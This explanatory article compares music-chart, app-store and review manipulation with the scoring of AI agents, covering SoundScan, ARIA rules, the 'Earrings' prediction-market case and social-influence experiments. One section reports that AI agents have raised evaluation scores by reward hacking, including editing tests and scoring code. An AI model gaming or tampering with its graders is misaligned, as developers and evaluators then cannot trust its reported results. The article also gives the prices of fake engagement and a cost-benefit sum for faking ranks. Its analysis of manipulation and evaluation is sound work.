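# What chart, app store and review manipulation teaches about AI agents that can influence their own success metrics

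## How a ranking is made and where it can be tampered with

A music chart, an app store's list of top downloads and a page of restaurants sorted by stars each combine many small acts into one ordered list. A ranking body adds up purchases, plays, installs or reviews, and people who have no time to compare thousands of records or apps consult the list instead. A high place brings money and attention, so people have tried for decades to reach one without making a better product. AI developers now have a related problem. They use tests to score AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents have raised their scores without doing the task.

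The measure is the number that stands in for quality or popularity, such as a count of sales, stars or correct answers. Real quality is what the ranking body wants the measure to track, which is either how good a thing is or how many people freely chose it. A counted event is a single act that goes into the total, and the reporter is the person or system that tells the ranking body about it. Manipulation is any action that moves the measure without a matching change in real quality.

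### From a sale to a chart position

The Australian music charts are a convenient case because ARIA (2026), the trade association of the country's record companies, compiles them and publishes its procedure in a code of practice from 24 August 2026. A record company first registers a title with its barcodes and catalogue numbers. An unregistered title cannot enter the main charts. During the week, shops record sales at the till and streaming services log plays. These businesses, called reporters, must send in their files by 10.30 on the Friday morning after the chart week ends.

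ARIA staff then check the data for abnormal patterns at one shop or a group of shops and ask the shop or the record company to explain them. A signing by the singer at the shop, for example, would be a good explanation. If there is no good explanation, ARIA removes the odd sales or, if it cannot separate them out, discards the shop's whole file for that week.

ARIA estimates national album sales from a sample of shops, multiplying their sales by a weighting factor derived from wholesale shipments. It leaves sales from signing sessions unweighted, because weighting them would assume similar crowds at other shops. It also converts streams into equivalent sales, using different rates for plays by paying subscribers and plays funded by advertising. Billboard, which publishes the main American charts, does the same. Since January 2026, according to Engadget's *Billboard's charts are increasingly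 weighted towards on-demand streaming*, 1,000 subscriber plays or 2,500 advertising-funded plays have counted as one album, down from 1,250 and 3,750. A subscriber's play therefore counts two and a half times as much as a free one, and fake plays are converted at the same rates. YouTube objected that "every play should count equally" and stopped supplying Billboard with data after 16 January. Any such formula depends on a judgement about what popularity is, and a chart covers only the data that shops and streaming services agree to supply.

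Once a computer has sorted the totals into a ranking, the ranking helps produce the popularity it measures. The Los Angeles Times' *SoundScan Uncovers Case of Falsified Sales* (February 1993) reported that shops and radio stations used Billboard's charts to order stock and choose songs for their playlists. Records that shops stock and stations play tend to sell more, and those sales enter the next week's count, so false sales can lead to real ones.

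The loop also makes late corrections less useful. ARIA can remove a title from past charts, but it has no duty to recalculate a chart if nobody reports the error by midday on the day after publication. The correction lag is the time between counting a manipulated event and removing it. Any decisions that shops and stations base on the chart during this lag rely on the wrong rankings.

### Five points of entry

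The simplest way to tamper with a ranking is to fake the events it counts. A band can leave a dozen old phones streaming its single all night with the sound off, and the streaming service will log thousands of plays that nobody heard. ARIA accepts only plays delivered to a "genuine consumer", but somebody has to detect the fake plays before they can be excluded.

Paying real people avoids that difficulty. A developer offers players of a popular game virtual coins for installing its own app, so every install comes from a real person with a real phone. This is called a paid or incentivised install. The person wanted the coins and may never open the app again.

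Other people tamper with the sales reports that feed a ranking. In February 1993 SoundScan, which collected till data for Billboard, confirmed that a small shop in Raleigh, North Carolina, had falsified its sales of four singles. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that the merchant had repeatedly scanned an unsold copy, which required no buyer, real or hired.

On a review site, the counted event is a judgement, and people can fake that too. A fake review is one that somebody invented, bought, or wrote with an undisclosed interest, such as a five-star review by a restaurant owner's cousin who never ate there. A fake review changes the average rating less when there are more honest reviews. Two fake five-star reviews would raise a restaurant with eight reviews from an average of 3.5 stars to 3.8, but would barely change the average of a restaurant with eight hundred.

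Someone can also tamper with a ranking without faking any events, by choosing which entries the ranking body measures. A student who sits an entrance exam ten times and submits only the best result hasn't cheated in any sitting. But each result contains some luck, so the best one tends to overstate the student's ability. If that ability stays the same and the luck follows a bell curve, the best of ten results is on average about one and a half standard deviations above the student's true level. A company can do the same through selective disclosure, which means having many versions of a product measured and publishing only the best result. Anomaly tests like ARIA's could in principle catch the phones or the shop in Raleigh, because both leave an odd pattern in the data, but they would not flag the student's result, because it is genuine.

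### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The idea that a number becomes less reliable once people act on it is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to the law was in a paper on British monetary policy that he gave at the bank's Sydney conference in July 1975. In its original wording, the law was that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

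Goodhart had in mind pressure from central banks. Britain had changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed troublesome and at times unhappy. Goodhart (2018) wrote in *Goodhart's law* that each central bank had targeted the version of the money supply with the steadiest past relationship to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, most severely for the versions the banks had chosen. He described the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and is much more categorical than Goodhart's "tend to". The term "Goodhart's law" now covers several kinds of failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant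 (2018) set out to distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Goodhart's law can hold without cheating, but Goodhart also remarked that authorities that have set a target want to show success, and may hold back when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result. This applies to anyone who runs a ranking. SoundScan was in a similar position. Accuracy was one of its main selling points, and the six big record manufacturers reportedly paid it about $5 million a year for its data, so it had good reason to catch cheats but less reason to announce how many it had found.

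Donald Campbell was an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law, which he stated in the 1970s, is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His clearest example was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test, and defended themselves by pointing out that higher scores on that test were exactly what everyone had agreed on.

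Campbell also compared Chicago's election results with its census figures. Elaborate precautions protected the vote and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while politicians had made little use of the census until shortly before he wrote. On this view, the strength of a measure's safeguards says little about its soundness unless one also knows what people stand to gain by distorting it.

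### Where promotion ends

A record company that buys advertising, or sends a singer to a shop to sign copies, is also trying to raise a record's chart position. The test of whether this is tampering is whether more people freely choose the record, since that is what the chart is meant to measure. A signing that persuades 300 people to buy the record should raise its position, whereas paying the shop to report 300 false sales raises the count without adding any buyers.

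Chart compilers cannot see whether a buyer chose a record freely, so they write rules about transactions. IRMA's *Singles and Album Charts Rules* state that the Irish charts should reflect popularity by reference to "genuine transactions". Labels may package and market a record as they like, but a release that breaks the rules does not count towards the chart. The Official Charts Company's *Chart Rules* explain that in Britain the company still tracks the sales of a release that breaks its rules, if the label has registered it correctly, but leaves it out of the published charts.

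ARIA's rules are more detailed. Record companies or shops must announce a signing or similar promotion at least five days ahead. Free copies do not count. An artist's own website cannot report sales unless it proves its independence or submits to outside audits, and a record company may not pay a retailer cash to influence sales. When a fan buys four copies of the same record in one transaction, ARIA counts one wherever it can, so the chart is closer to a count of people than of money. But a label may combine the sales of any number of versions of an album, as long as each contains at least 90% of the standard album's tracks, so a fan who buys several editions may still be counted more than once.

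Discounts are even harder to judge. Suppose a label gives a chain of shops a thousand free copies of a single, and the shops sell them for a quarter of the usual price. The label loses money on every copy, but each buyer chose the record and paid for it, so the recorded sales are real. The major labels supplied free singles in this way in the summer of 1992, and SoundScan counted the sales in full. In the label's defence, a low price is an ordinary way to win customers. The objection is that the chart treats a purchase at a quarter of the price as a sign of the same liking as a purchase at full price, and the label has in effect bought the difference. The single's position is fair if real quality means how many people freely chose the record, but too high if it means how much they wanted it.

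Chart compilers set cutoffs for what counts as a sale. The Official Charts Company's *Official UK Singles Chart Rules* (2020) required a download to have a dealer price, the price the shop pays, of at least £0.40. The exact figure is arbitrary, since a listener's taste is no different at 39 pence than at 40, but a minimum price does stop labels from supplying shops for nothing. The money does not have to come from the listener. ARIA counts a copy that a customer gets by watching advertisements, provided that the record company receives advertising money for it.

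### The same steps in the test of an AI agent

An agent's evaluation runs through much the same stages. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. In one example, the agent must repair a login system that accepts empty passwords. It reads files, edits them and runs commands. Every attempt produces a transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and an outcome, which is the state it leaves behind. The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database contains no reservation.

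A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then scores the transcript, the outcome or both. For the login repair, a program might check that the system now rejects an empty password while a language model rates the quality of the code. A passed check is the counted event, the grader is the reporter, and the score is the measure. As with streams and sales, somebody has to decide how to combine the results. Anthropic describes evaluations in which every grader must pass the work and others in which a weighted total must reach a threshold. Someone must also decide how to count repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time, and all three times about 42% of the time. All three figures accurately describe the same agent, so a developer who can choose which to report can practice a mild form of selective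 disclosure.

Like a chart position, the score then has consequences. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, developers, users and independent evaluators draw on such results when making decisions about real-world use. Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more frequent, whether or not it deserved its score.

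Reward hacking is when an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces it to the use of stand-ins for the real goal, such as user ratings for helpful conversation or passing tests for working code. NIST, the American standards institute, judges cheating on evaluations by what the evaluator intended, not by whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. The definition of chart manipulation is similar, since it also requires no bad motive. NIST adds that loopholes penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions, much as a rigged chart penalises an honest record label.

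Intent does not settle every case. In a test about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution failed the test as written, even though Anthropic considered it better for the customer.

A record company can use crowds, bots or cash to inflate the events a chart counts, such as sales, but it cannot ordinarily change the total on the chart compiler's computer. An AI agent may be able to change its score directly. Coding agents need permission to write and run code, and the test files or scoring program may be on the same machine. NIST warns that code execution opens many new ways to reach unintended solutions, and evaluators have already recorded models modifying tests and scoring code. Reward hacking is called grader tampering when the agent changes the scoring code, the test data or the reported score. Grader tampering does not require any counted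 events, so checking the events for odd patterns may not reveal it. How much an agent can tamper with depends on the permissions its developer sets. If the grader runs on another machine and the agent cannot edit the tests, the agent has to manipulate the counted events, as a record company does.

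## When faking a rank pays, and what a false rank does to real demand

Whether a false rank is worth buying comes down to a short sum. Let G be what the rank earns, c the cost of one fake event, N the number of fake events it takes, p the chance of being caught and F the penalty. Faking pays, on average, when

G > cN + pF

Suppose a higher chart place would earn a record label $10,000, and reaching it takes 20,000 fake plays at half a cent each, or $100 in total. If the penalty is $20,000, the scheme pays as long as the chance of being caught is below 49.5%. Doubling the price of a fake play would lower that threshold only to 49%, while doubling the penalty would halve it. When fake plays are this cheap, the expected penalty makes up nearly all of the cost that the gain has to exceed.

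Prices for fake engagement vary mainly with the human work involved. Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, collected sellers' prices and found that 1,000 views cost from $1.40 on TikTok to $6.70 on YouTube, while 1,000 positive comments cost at least $93. According to *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019), an app install cost 33 to 55 cents and a written review in Apple's store cost $3.41 to $4.24. A review therefore costs roughly a thousand times as much as a view, but a restaurant with eight reviews may need only two more. Buyers can compare many sellers. In *An analysis of fake social media engagement services*, Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues (2022) tracked the catalogues and prices of more than fifty resellers every day for four months.

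The profit from a false rank used to go mostly to people with a stake in the product, such as a label, an app developer or a musician like Michael Smith, who used bots to collect royalties. Prediction markets now let people outside the music business profit too, by betting on chart positions. Bettors buy contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%.

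### The bet on "Earrings"

"Earrings", a song by the American singer Malcolm Todd, had been in the top five of Spotify's daily US chart for weeks when its plays jumped by about 70% between Sunday 28 and Monday 29 June 2026, and it reached No. 1 for the first time. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026) reported that Spotify then removed more than 500,000 plays it did not believe came from genuine listeners. By then Kalshi, a prediction market regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had used the inflated figures to settle a market with about $3 million in trading.

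Spotify appears to have removed roughly the whole increase. *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans*, from Garbage Day, a newsletter that tracks streaming figures, found that the song beat its previous best day by more than half a million plays, almost all from the United States.

Accounts of the bet differ. Music Business Worldwide described it as a market on June's most-streamed song, but Garbage Day and Caleb Davies, a trader who lost money on it, gave the question as "Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June?" The second wording would make the bet much easier to manipulate, because a song would have to reach #1 on only one day, and half a million extra plays were enough for that. They would hardly change a month's total for a song that already had some 750,000 plays a day.

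The fake plays were apparently "wholly unconnected" to Todd and his label, according to The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026), which suggested that the culprit chose the song because it was easy to push and would pay well. The case for a betting motive is circumstantial. Spotify confirmed that the plays were artificial but offered no opinion on the cause, according to Complete Music Update's *Spotify zaps half a million streams*. Gil (2026), in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, found no definitive evidence that Kalshi traders were responsible. Nobody appears to have been publicly identified as the culprit since.

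*‘The Whistleblower’ Explains* (Davies, 2026) is the source of much of the evidence. Davies, who raised the alarm, says he had risked $4,500 on "Earrings" not reaching No. 1, so he is an interested party, but much of his account rests on chart data that others can check. He had grown suspicious of two other songs a day earlier. Plays nearly always fall from Saturday to Sunday, and that weekend they fell for 195 of about 200 charting songs and rose for only four. Two of the four were established hits, by Olivia Dean and Drake, and all their excess plays came from the United States. On Polymarket, a rival exchange where every trade is public, Davies found one account holding over 100,000 shares in Dean's song and over 20,000 in Drake's. He concedes that this did not prove who was manipulating the plays. Polymarket did not offer a bet on "Earrings", so whoever profited from that song did so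 elsewhere.

Davies also calculated that the jump in "Earrings" was an "11.24 sigma event", with a one in 77 octillion chance of happening at random. That figure assumes that daily changes in plays follow a bell curve, which they probably don't, since a popular video can legitimately increase a song's plays overnight. The concentration of the extra plays in one country and Spotify's own finding are much better evidence.

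### What the plays cost and what the bet could earn

Journalists have twice bought Spotify plays to see how easy it was. For *46 000 streams for SEK 500*, two reporters at the Swedish news site Breakit looped a podcast jingle into a two-minute track and got it 46,000 plays in less than two weeks for about €50, or about a tenth of a cent per play. In an older test, Music Business Worldwide's *Forget about fake artists*, the writer paid $50 for just over 10,000 plays, or about half a cent each. According to Davies, Spotify removed 523,000 plays from "Earrings", which would have cost between about €570 and $2,600 at these prices.

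The actual cost may have been higher, since neither test involved half a million plays from one country in a day. But a separate estimate gives a similar sum. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* put the cost of verifying one fake American account at $0.26 in the year to July 2025. Someone using 10,000 accounts to play the song 52 times each would have paid $2,600 for verification, plus the cost of software and internet connections.

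Traders gave "Earrings" about a 2.5% chance in the week before the jump, according to The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026). A contract bought for 2.5 cents that pays $1 returns 40 times the stake, or $39 in profit per dollar, so a $67 stake at that price would have covered $2,600 worth of fake plays. Press reports give lower multiples, around 20 times in the same article and roughly 30 in Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams*, based on a price below 3%. A buyer whose own purchases drove the price up would have averaged less than 40 times.

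The $3 million covers trading in the whole market, so it doesn't show how much one person could have made. Davies reports that the open interest in "Earrings", meaning the contracts outstanding, rose from $2,000 to over $70,000 in the days before the surge, while bets on other unlikely artists did not increase. If each of those dollars stands for one contract paying $1, a trader who bought the additional 68,000 contracts at 2.5 cents would have spent $1,700 and collected $68,000. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because several people may have shared the purchases and the price probably rose as they bought.

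Including the cost of the fake plays, such a trader would have risked about $4,300 to win $68,000. The scheme could have failed, since the songs by Dean and Drake rose for two days but never reached the top. But at these odds it breaks even, before any penalty, if it works about one time in sixteen.

A different case from 2026 suggests how large the penalty might be. George Santos, a former US congressman, traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, an outcome he controlled, and made misleading public statements to move the price. Kalshi fined him $71,356, four times his profit of $17,839.57, and banned him for life, according to its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). *Kalshi CEO clashes with disgraced former Congressman George Santos* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the CFTC separately ordered him to pay $35,000. If a successful "Earrings" trader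 faced a fine of four times the winnings, the scheme would stop paying once the chance of being caught passed 24%. Adding a regulator's fine in the same proportion as Santos's would lower that threshold to about 16%. A criminal case would lower it further, and a former lawyer for the US securities regulator told Benzinga that the fake plays may have been a federal crime.

The p in the condition is the chance that somebody identifies the culprit, which is much harder than spotting odd plays. These thresholds are therefore harder to reach than they might seem from how Spotify found the fake plays within days. Santos was easier to identify because he traded under his own name on his own movements. If a person buys plays from an anonymous seller and contracts through an ordinary account, Spotify can see the plays and Kalshi can see the trades, but somebody has to connect them.

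### Paying before the correction

Removing the plays would have spoiled the scheme if Kalshi had waited to pay out. By Davies's account, he sent Kalshi his evidence on Monday, before "Earrings" had moved on the chart, and asked it to delay payment until someone had investigated. He wrote again on Tuesday, after the song reached No. 1. Six hours later, Kalshi's head of enforcement replied that "only Spotify can verify" whether the numbers were genuine, and that others had suggested plausible innocent explanations. Kalshi paid out minutes later. Spotify removed the plays the next day, which was quick by the standards of most charts but too late to stop the payout.

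Davies argues that a delay would have done almost no harm, and says Kalshi had taken three days to settle one earlier result in the same market and more than a week to settle another. In Kalshi's defence, an exchange that stops payment whenever a losing trader complains gives every loser a reason to complain. A fixed waiting period for all chart bets would avoid this, because nobody would have to judge a complaint before delaying payment.

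Waiting is also not enough when the odds are this long. Suppose Kalshi always waited for Spotify's checks and cancelled bets whenever they found fake plays, but nobody ever punished the culprit. The trader above would still break even if one attempt in sixteen got through, so Spotify would have to catch about 94% of attempts to make the scheme unprofitable. Detection therefore has to be combined with fines. Spotify withholds royalties on manipulated plays, which removes the usual reward for faking them, but a bettor does not depend on royalties.

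After the episode, a source at Spotify told The Hollywood Reporter that the company would add checks before it publishes its charts. Spotify also asked Kalshi and Polymarket to take down its logo. Davies wrote in late July that Kalshi had stopped listing new Spotify markets but still allowed trading in the July one, and that it had not reversed the June payout or compensated the traders who lost.

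### Whether false popularity becomes real

Whoever pushed "Earrings" to the top needed it there for only a day, but a label that buys a rank usually hopes that real listeners will follow the fake ones. If they do, the gain grows and the label can stop paying for plays. Experiments can test whether this happens. It is hard to tell from chart histories, because labels tend to promote a record in several ways at once and nobody knows how it would have sold without the fake plays.

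*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports an experiment that the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts ran on a website they had built. Their 12,207 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Early participants' downloads produced a true ranking. Salganik and Watts then sent newcomers to separate copies of the site. One copy kept the true download counts. In others, the researchers inverted the ranking, so that the most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second with the second-last, and so on. After that, they counted every new download honestly. Another group saw no counts, and its choices measured each song's appeal.

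For most songs the false ranking was self-fulfilling. Songs that had gained from the swap attracted more real downloads than they did on the unaltered site, and songs that had lost attracted fewer. The exceptions were the very best songs, which started at the bottom but recovered their popularity in the long run because enough people tried them and liked them. The ranking as a whole therefore did not stay reversed, though popularity remained less closely tied to appeal than on the unaltered site. People also downloaded fewer songs overall where the ranking was false. A likely reason is that the list steered them towards songs they did not care for, and some stopped looking.

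Good songs were easier to find in this experiment than they would be in a real shop. Listening was free and took a couple of minutes, so a participant could easily discover a good song near the bottom of 48, whereas few people ever get that far down a list of a hundred thousand titles. But the researchers also applied the most extreme distortion possible, while a real manipulator usually moves one title, and the good songs might have kept climbing if the experiment had run longer. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed earlier experiments in which popularity had at first strongly favoured the worse options, and found that the better ones gained ground in each. In a larger experiment of his own, which he ran until the results settled, the better option won every time. These results are reassuring about the long run,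 but the bet on "Earrings" needed only one seven-day chart week.

A much smaller push can have a surprisingly lasting effect. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor worked with a social news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave 4,049 of 101,281 new comments a single upvote and 1,942 a single downvote as soon as they appeared, leaving the rest as a control group. Users, who didn't know about the experiment, viewed the comments more than ten million times and rated them 308,515 times. Because the first votes were assigned at random, the comments in each group were equally good on average, so any later difference between the groups was due to that vote.

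On this site, the first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched one. The advantage accumulated, and the final scores of these comments were 25% higher on average. Later votes did not correct this within the five months. False downvotes made some readers more likely to vote the comment down, but others responded with upvotes, and the final scores ended up about the same as in the control group.

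The upward effect also varied by subject. The researchers detected it in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or general news. The 25% is therefore an average over quite different communities, and applying it to songs or restaurants would be rash.

In the music experiment the best songs recovered from a huge distortion of their rank, while in the other experiment a single vote had a lasting effect on comments. One possible explanation for the difference is that participants on the music site could play a song before deciding to download it, which gave them independent evidence of its quality. A comment is probably read once, in passing, with the score beside it, and readers soon move on to newer ones. Another explanation is that the music result concerns the extremes. The false rank did persist for most songs, which were neither brilliant nor awful, just as the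 effect of the vote persisted for comments. Somebody with a middling product therefore has more to gain from a bought rank than the recovery of the best songs would suggest.

Both experiments give reason to expect that a false rank will create some real demand. But the downloads in one and the votes in the other were free, so a label can't use the results to estimate how many paying customers 10,000 fake plays will bring.

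### When manipulation makes a rating more informative

*Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (2006), by the information systems researcher Chrysanthos Dellarocas, showed that manipulation can make ratings more or less useful, depending on who does it. In his model, firms of differing quality post anonymous praise for their own products, at a cost, and consumers read a mixture of honest and planted opinions. The forum becomes more informative than it would be without manipulation if better firms plant more praise than worse ones, and less informative if worse firms plant more.

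A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a restaurant's rating is its true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally, so half of the variation in ratings reflects quality. If every restaurant adds fake stars, and adds half a star more for each extra star of true quality, a one-star gap in quality becomes a gap of one and a half stars in the ratings, while the random error stays the same size. The share of the variation that reflects quality rises from 50% to 69%. If restaurants instead add half a star less for each extra star of quality, the gap shrinks to half a star and the share falls to 20%. If they all add the same amount, every rating rises and the share stays at 50%.

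Salganik and Watts's upside-down chart resembles an extreme version of the harmful case, with the weakest songs receiving the largest boost. "Earrings" fits neither pattern, because a bettor chooses a song for its odds and its distance from the top, regardless of its quality. Such manipulation acts as additional random error. If it doubled the variance of the error in the restaurant example, the share would fall from 50% to 33%.

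Whether good or bad firms manipulate more depends on what one more fake review is worth to each. A good restaurant may profit more, because the diners whom the review attracts will like the food and come back. But a restaurant with three poor reviews may need a fake one far more than a restaurant with a hundred glowing reviews does. In Dellarocas's model, better firms manipulate more when the net payoff from extra manipulation rises with quality, and less when it falls. Determining which case applies to a real market requires evidence on which sellers buy fake reviews.

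Dellarocas's result also assumes that consumers know how much firms of each quality tend to exaggerate and discount the ratings accordingly. A traveller who takes every star at face value will expect too much of all the restaurants. If better restaurants exaggerate more, though, the traveller will still tend to rank them correctly, which is enough to choose between two of them.

Manipulation may hurt firms even when it does not hurt consumers. Consumers assume that every firm exaggerates, so they mark down honest firms too, and an honest firm has to buy praise just to avoid being underrated. Dellarocas called this a "rat race". He showed that in a broad class of markets, provided that honest opinions are accurate enough, every firm would be better off if manipulation were impossible. He therefore favoured filters that make each fake opinion more expensive, and concluded that as the volume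 of honest reviews grows, firms stand to gain more from such filters than consumers do.

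## Corrupted sales reports and the music charts

For decades, American record labels competed to influence what shops told Billboard. Until May 1991, Billboard built its album chart from these reports, mostly taken by telephone.

### Ranked lists and free refrigerators

Geoff Mayfield, a longtime Billboard staff member, told The Ringer (2021) how the weekly calls worked. A shop listed its 30 best-selling albums in order, then named a set number of other titles that were selling "strong" and a set number selling "good". Billboard weighted these lists and combined them into a chart of 200 albums.

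The lists contained no sales figures. The media scholars McCourt and Rothenbuhler (1997) pointed out in *SoundScan and the consolidation of control in the popular music industry* that a ranking cannot show whether an album sold one copy more than the next or 100,000 more. A shop assistant could therefore help a record just by moving it from "good" to "strong", without inventing a number that somebody might check.

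Labels gave shops reasons to misreport sales. Tom Silverman, who ran the rap label Tommy Boy, said in 1992 that the major labels had given retailers refrigerators and microwaves in exchange for reports. McCourt and Rothenbuhler quote a Rolling Stone writer as saying that labels had plenty of stores "wired". The usual aim was to make a new act look popular so that concert promoters, television producers and radio stations would take it up. This was cheap because one gift to a shop manager could replace a great many fake purchases.

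Other errors were honest. Shops reported to several Billboard charts, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyrus, Brooks Give Their All to Record Sales*, staff often entered country albums on the country list but not on the more prestigious pop list. McCourt and Rothenbuhler found that staff in rock-oriented shops did the same with rhythm and blues albums. Some musicians preferred this. The country singer Randy Travis did not want shops to report his albums to the Top Pop Albums chart because he feared country fans would think less of him.

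Staff also guessed. In May, they might naturally assume that a famous singer's January album was still selling. Chris Molanphy, a chart historian, told The Ringer that the old system was more "mass delusion" than pure corruption.

### The switch to barcodes

Michael Shalett and Mike Fine founded SoundScan as a research service for record companies, not as a way to reform the charts. The companies knew how many records they had shipped but often waited months to learn how many had come back unsold. SoundScan recorded a sale each time a shop scanned an album's barcode at the till.

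Billboard began using the data for its pop and country album charts in the issue dated 25 May 1991. In that issue, Billboard (1991) said the figures came from more than 2,000 record shops and over 4,000 discount and department stores, which together sold about 40% of the country's records. It also warned that comparisons with the previous week would not always be meaningful.

The chart changed abruptly. Garth Brooks's country album *No Fences* rose from No. 16 to No. 4, and an album by Dwight Yoakam, another country singer, rose from No. 181 to No. 96. Sting's *The Soul Cages*, released in January, fell from No. 22 to No. 56.

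Thirty years later, the country journalist Brian Mansfield recalled that the number of country albums on the chart had risen from 20 to 34 that week, and the number in the top 50 from three to nine. His figure of 34 is probably slightly too high, because the Los Angeles Times' *POP ALBUM CHART*, written a week after the switch, counted 31 country albums and gave 34 as the number of old releases that had returned to the chart. If there were 20 country albums before, the number still rose by more than half.

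*Efil4zaggin*, by the rap group N.W.A, entered the new album chart at No. 2. In the same week it entered Billboard's rhythm and blues chart, which still relied on shops' own reports, at No. 50. The two charts drew on different shops, so the counting method does not explain the whole gap, but it is hard to believe that the country's second-best-selling album was only the fiftieth most popular in its own genre.

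### Bribery, guesswork and missing shops

Some of the change in the chart probably came from surveying different shops rather than from removing corruption, because Billboard changed the shops in the same week as the method. The old chart was also unusually incomplete by then. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Accidental Chart Revolution*, six large retail chains with perhaps 24% of national record sales had signed exclusive contracts with SoundScan and stopped reporting to Billboard by January 1991. The new chart included their sales again. Billboard thought that many of the 34 returning albums would never have dropped off if large retailers had kept reporting.

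The old lists were also too short. Shops named at most 130 albums for a chart with 200 places, and the wholesalers that stocked the record racks in discount and department stores named only 50. If a country album was the sixtieth best seller on those racks, its sales there did not count towards the chart until the switch.

These two causes, together with the habit of leaving country off the pop list, could explain most of the country albums' rise. Bribery explains it less well. The major labels sold country music too, so they had little reason to pay shops to ignore it. Bribes for other records would have pushed every record without a bribe behind it down the chart, not only country albums.

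Bribery better explains what happened to new acts, since they were the ones labels most wanted to make look popular. The number of albums aimed at college audiences fell from 18 to 11 in the week of the switch. But the shops missing from the data would produce the same result. Tower Records, a chain known for its wide selection, and most independent shops were not yet supplying data.

SoundScan had been collecting data privately before Billboard's switch, so the two systems can be compared over the same weeks. Mariah Carey was No. 1 in SoundScan's figures for ten of the 11 weeks in which she topped Billboard's old chart, so bribes and guesses did little to distort the top position in those weeks. But a clear best seller is easy to identify, and a few false reports could move an album much further in the lower half of the chart, where the gaps in sales were smaller.

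The Village Voice compared the singles charts just before and after SoundScan and found that the old system had placed more than a quarter of singles at least ten positions too high. This comparison doesn't isolate bribery either, because a record could be ranked too high whether the shop assistant reporting its sales was dishonest or mistaken.

Nobody seems to have measured the share due to bribery. Someone could have estimated it by comparing a shop's telephoned list with its till records for the same week. This was possible in principle, because at least two chains, Record Bar and National Record Mart, reported under both systems. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to conclude that bribery was common enough for the industry to talk about it openly, but that the jump in country music was mainly due to poor sampling and honest misreporting.

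The honest errors mattered just as much to the musicians. In *When Market Information Constitutes Fields*, Anand and Peterson (2000) used the Billboard chart as a case study to argue that companies understand their market through the information that circulates about it, so changing how that information is compiled can disrupt a whole industry. Labels had promoted country and rap as minority tastes partly because the chart made them look that way. Once labels could see that Garth Brooks was outselling pop stars, Molanphy said, they promoted him accordingly.

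### The objection that SoundScan favoured chains

Many label executives were furious about the new chart. Billboard (1991) reported their complaints in its 1 June issue, and these implied that the new chart had replaced one distortion with another. Mike Bone of Mercury Records said that several of his new acts had vanished from the chart. Richard Palmese of MCA Records argued that the missing retailers, such as Tower, made unknown musicians popular, while the chains and discount stores sold records that were already successful. Paul Smith of Sony thought that the discount stores counted for too much and that country albums were over-represented as a result.

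The executives had their own reasons to criticize SoundScan. It wanted about $800,000 a year from each of the six major distributors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Glitch in Billboard's Sales Chart?* (1991), none had signed up three weeks after the switch, and some insiders saw the criticism as a way to bargain down the price. The labels had also just lost a chart they knew how to influence. But Billboard's publisher accepted that some of the concerns were legitimate, and SoundScan promised to install scanners in 300 more independent shops.

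Six years later, McCourt and Rothenbuhler made a more careful version of the objection. SoundScan by then claimed to cover 85% of American music sales, but only 600 of the 10,800 shops it surveyed were independent record stores. In Iowa City, it counted the three chain outlets and none of the three independents. Its sample consisted of shops that owned scanners and had signed contracts. The shops that made the remaining 15% of sales differed in both stock and customers, so the sample was less representative than a random one of the same size would have been. The shop counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, since a small independent store sells fewer records than a large chain outlet, but adding more chain stores would not have corrected it.

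They also compared several years of charts before and after the switch. The average number of new songs entering the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, fell from 7.4 to 6.6 a week. New entries to the country album chart fell from 1.7 to 1.4 a week. New entries to the main album chart fell by less, and that decline was not statistically significant. New records also entered the charts much higher after the switch. Seven new albums entered the top 15 of the country chart in the 173 weeks before the switch, compared with 50 in the 185 weeks after.

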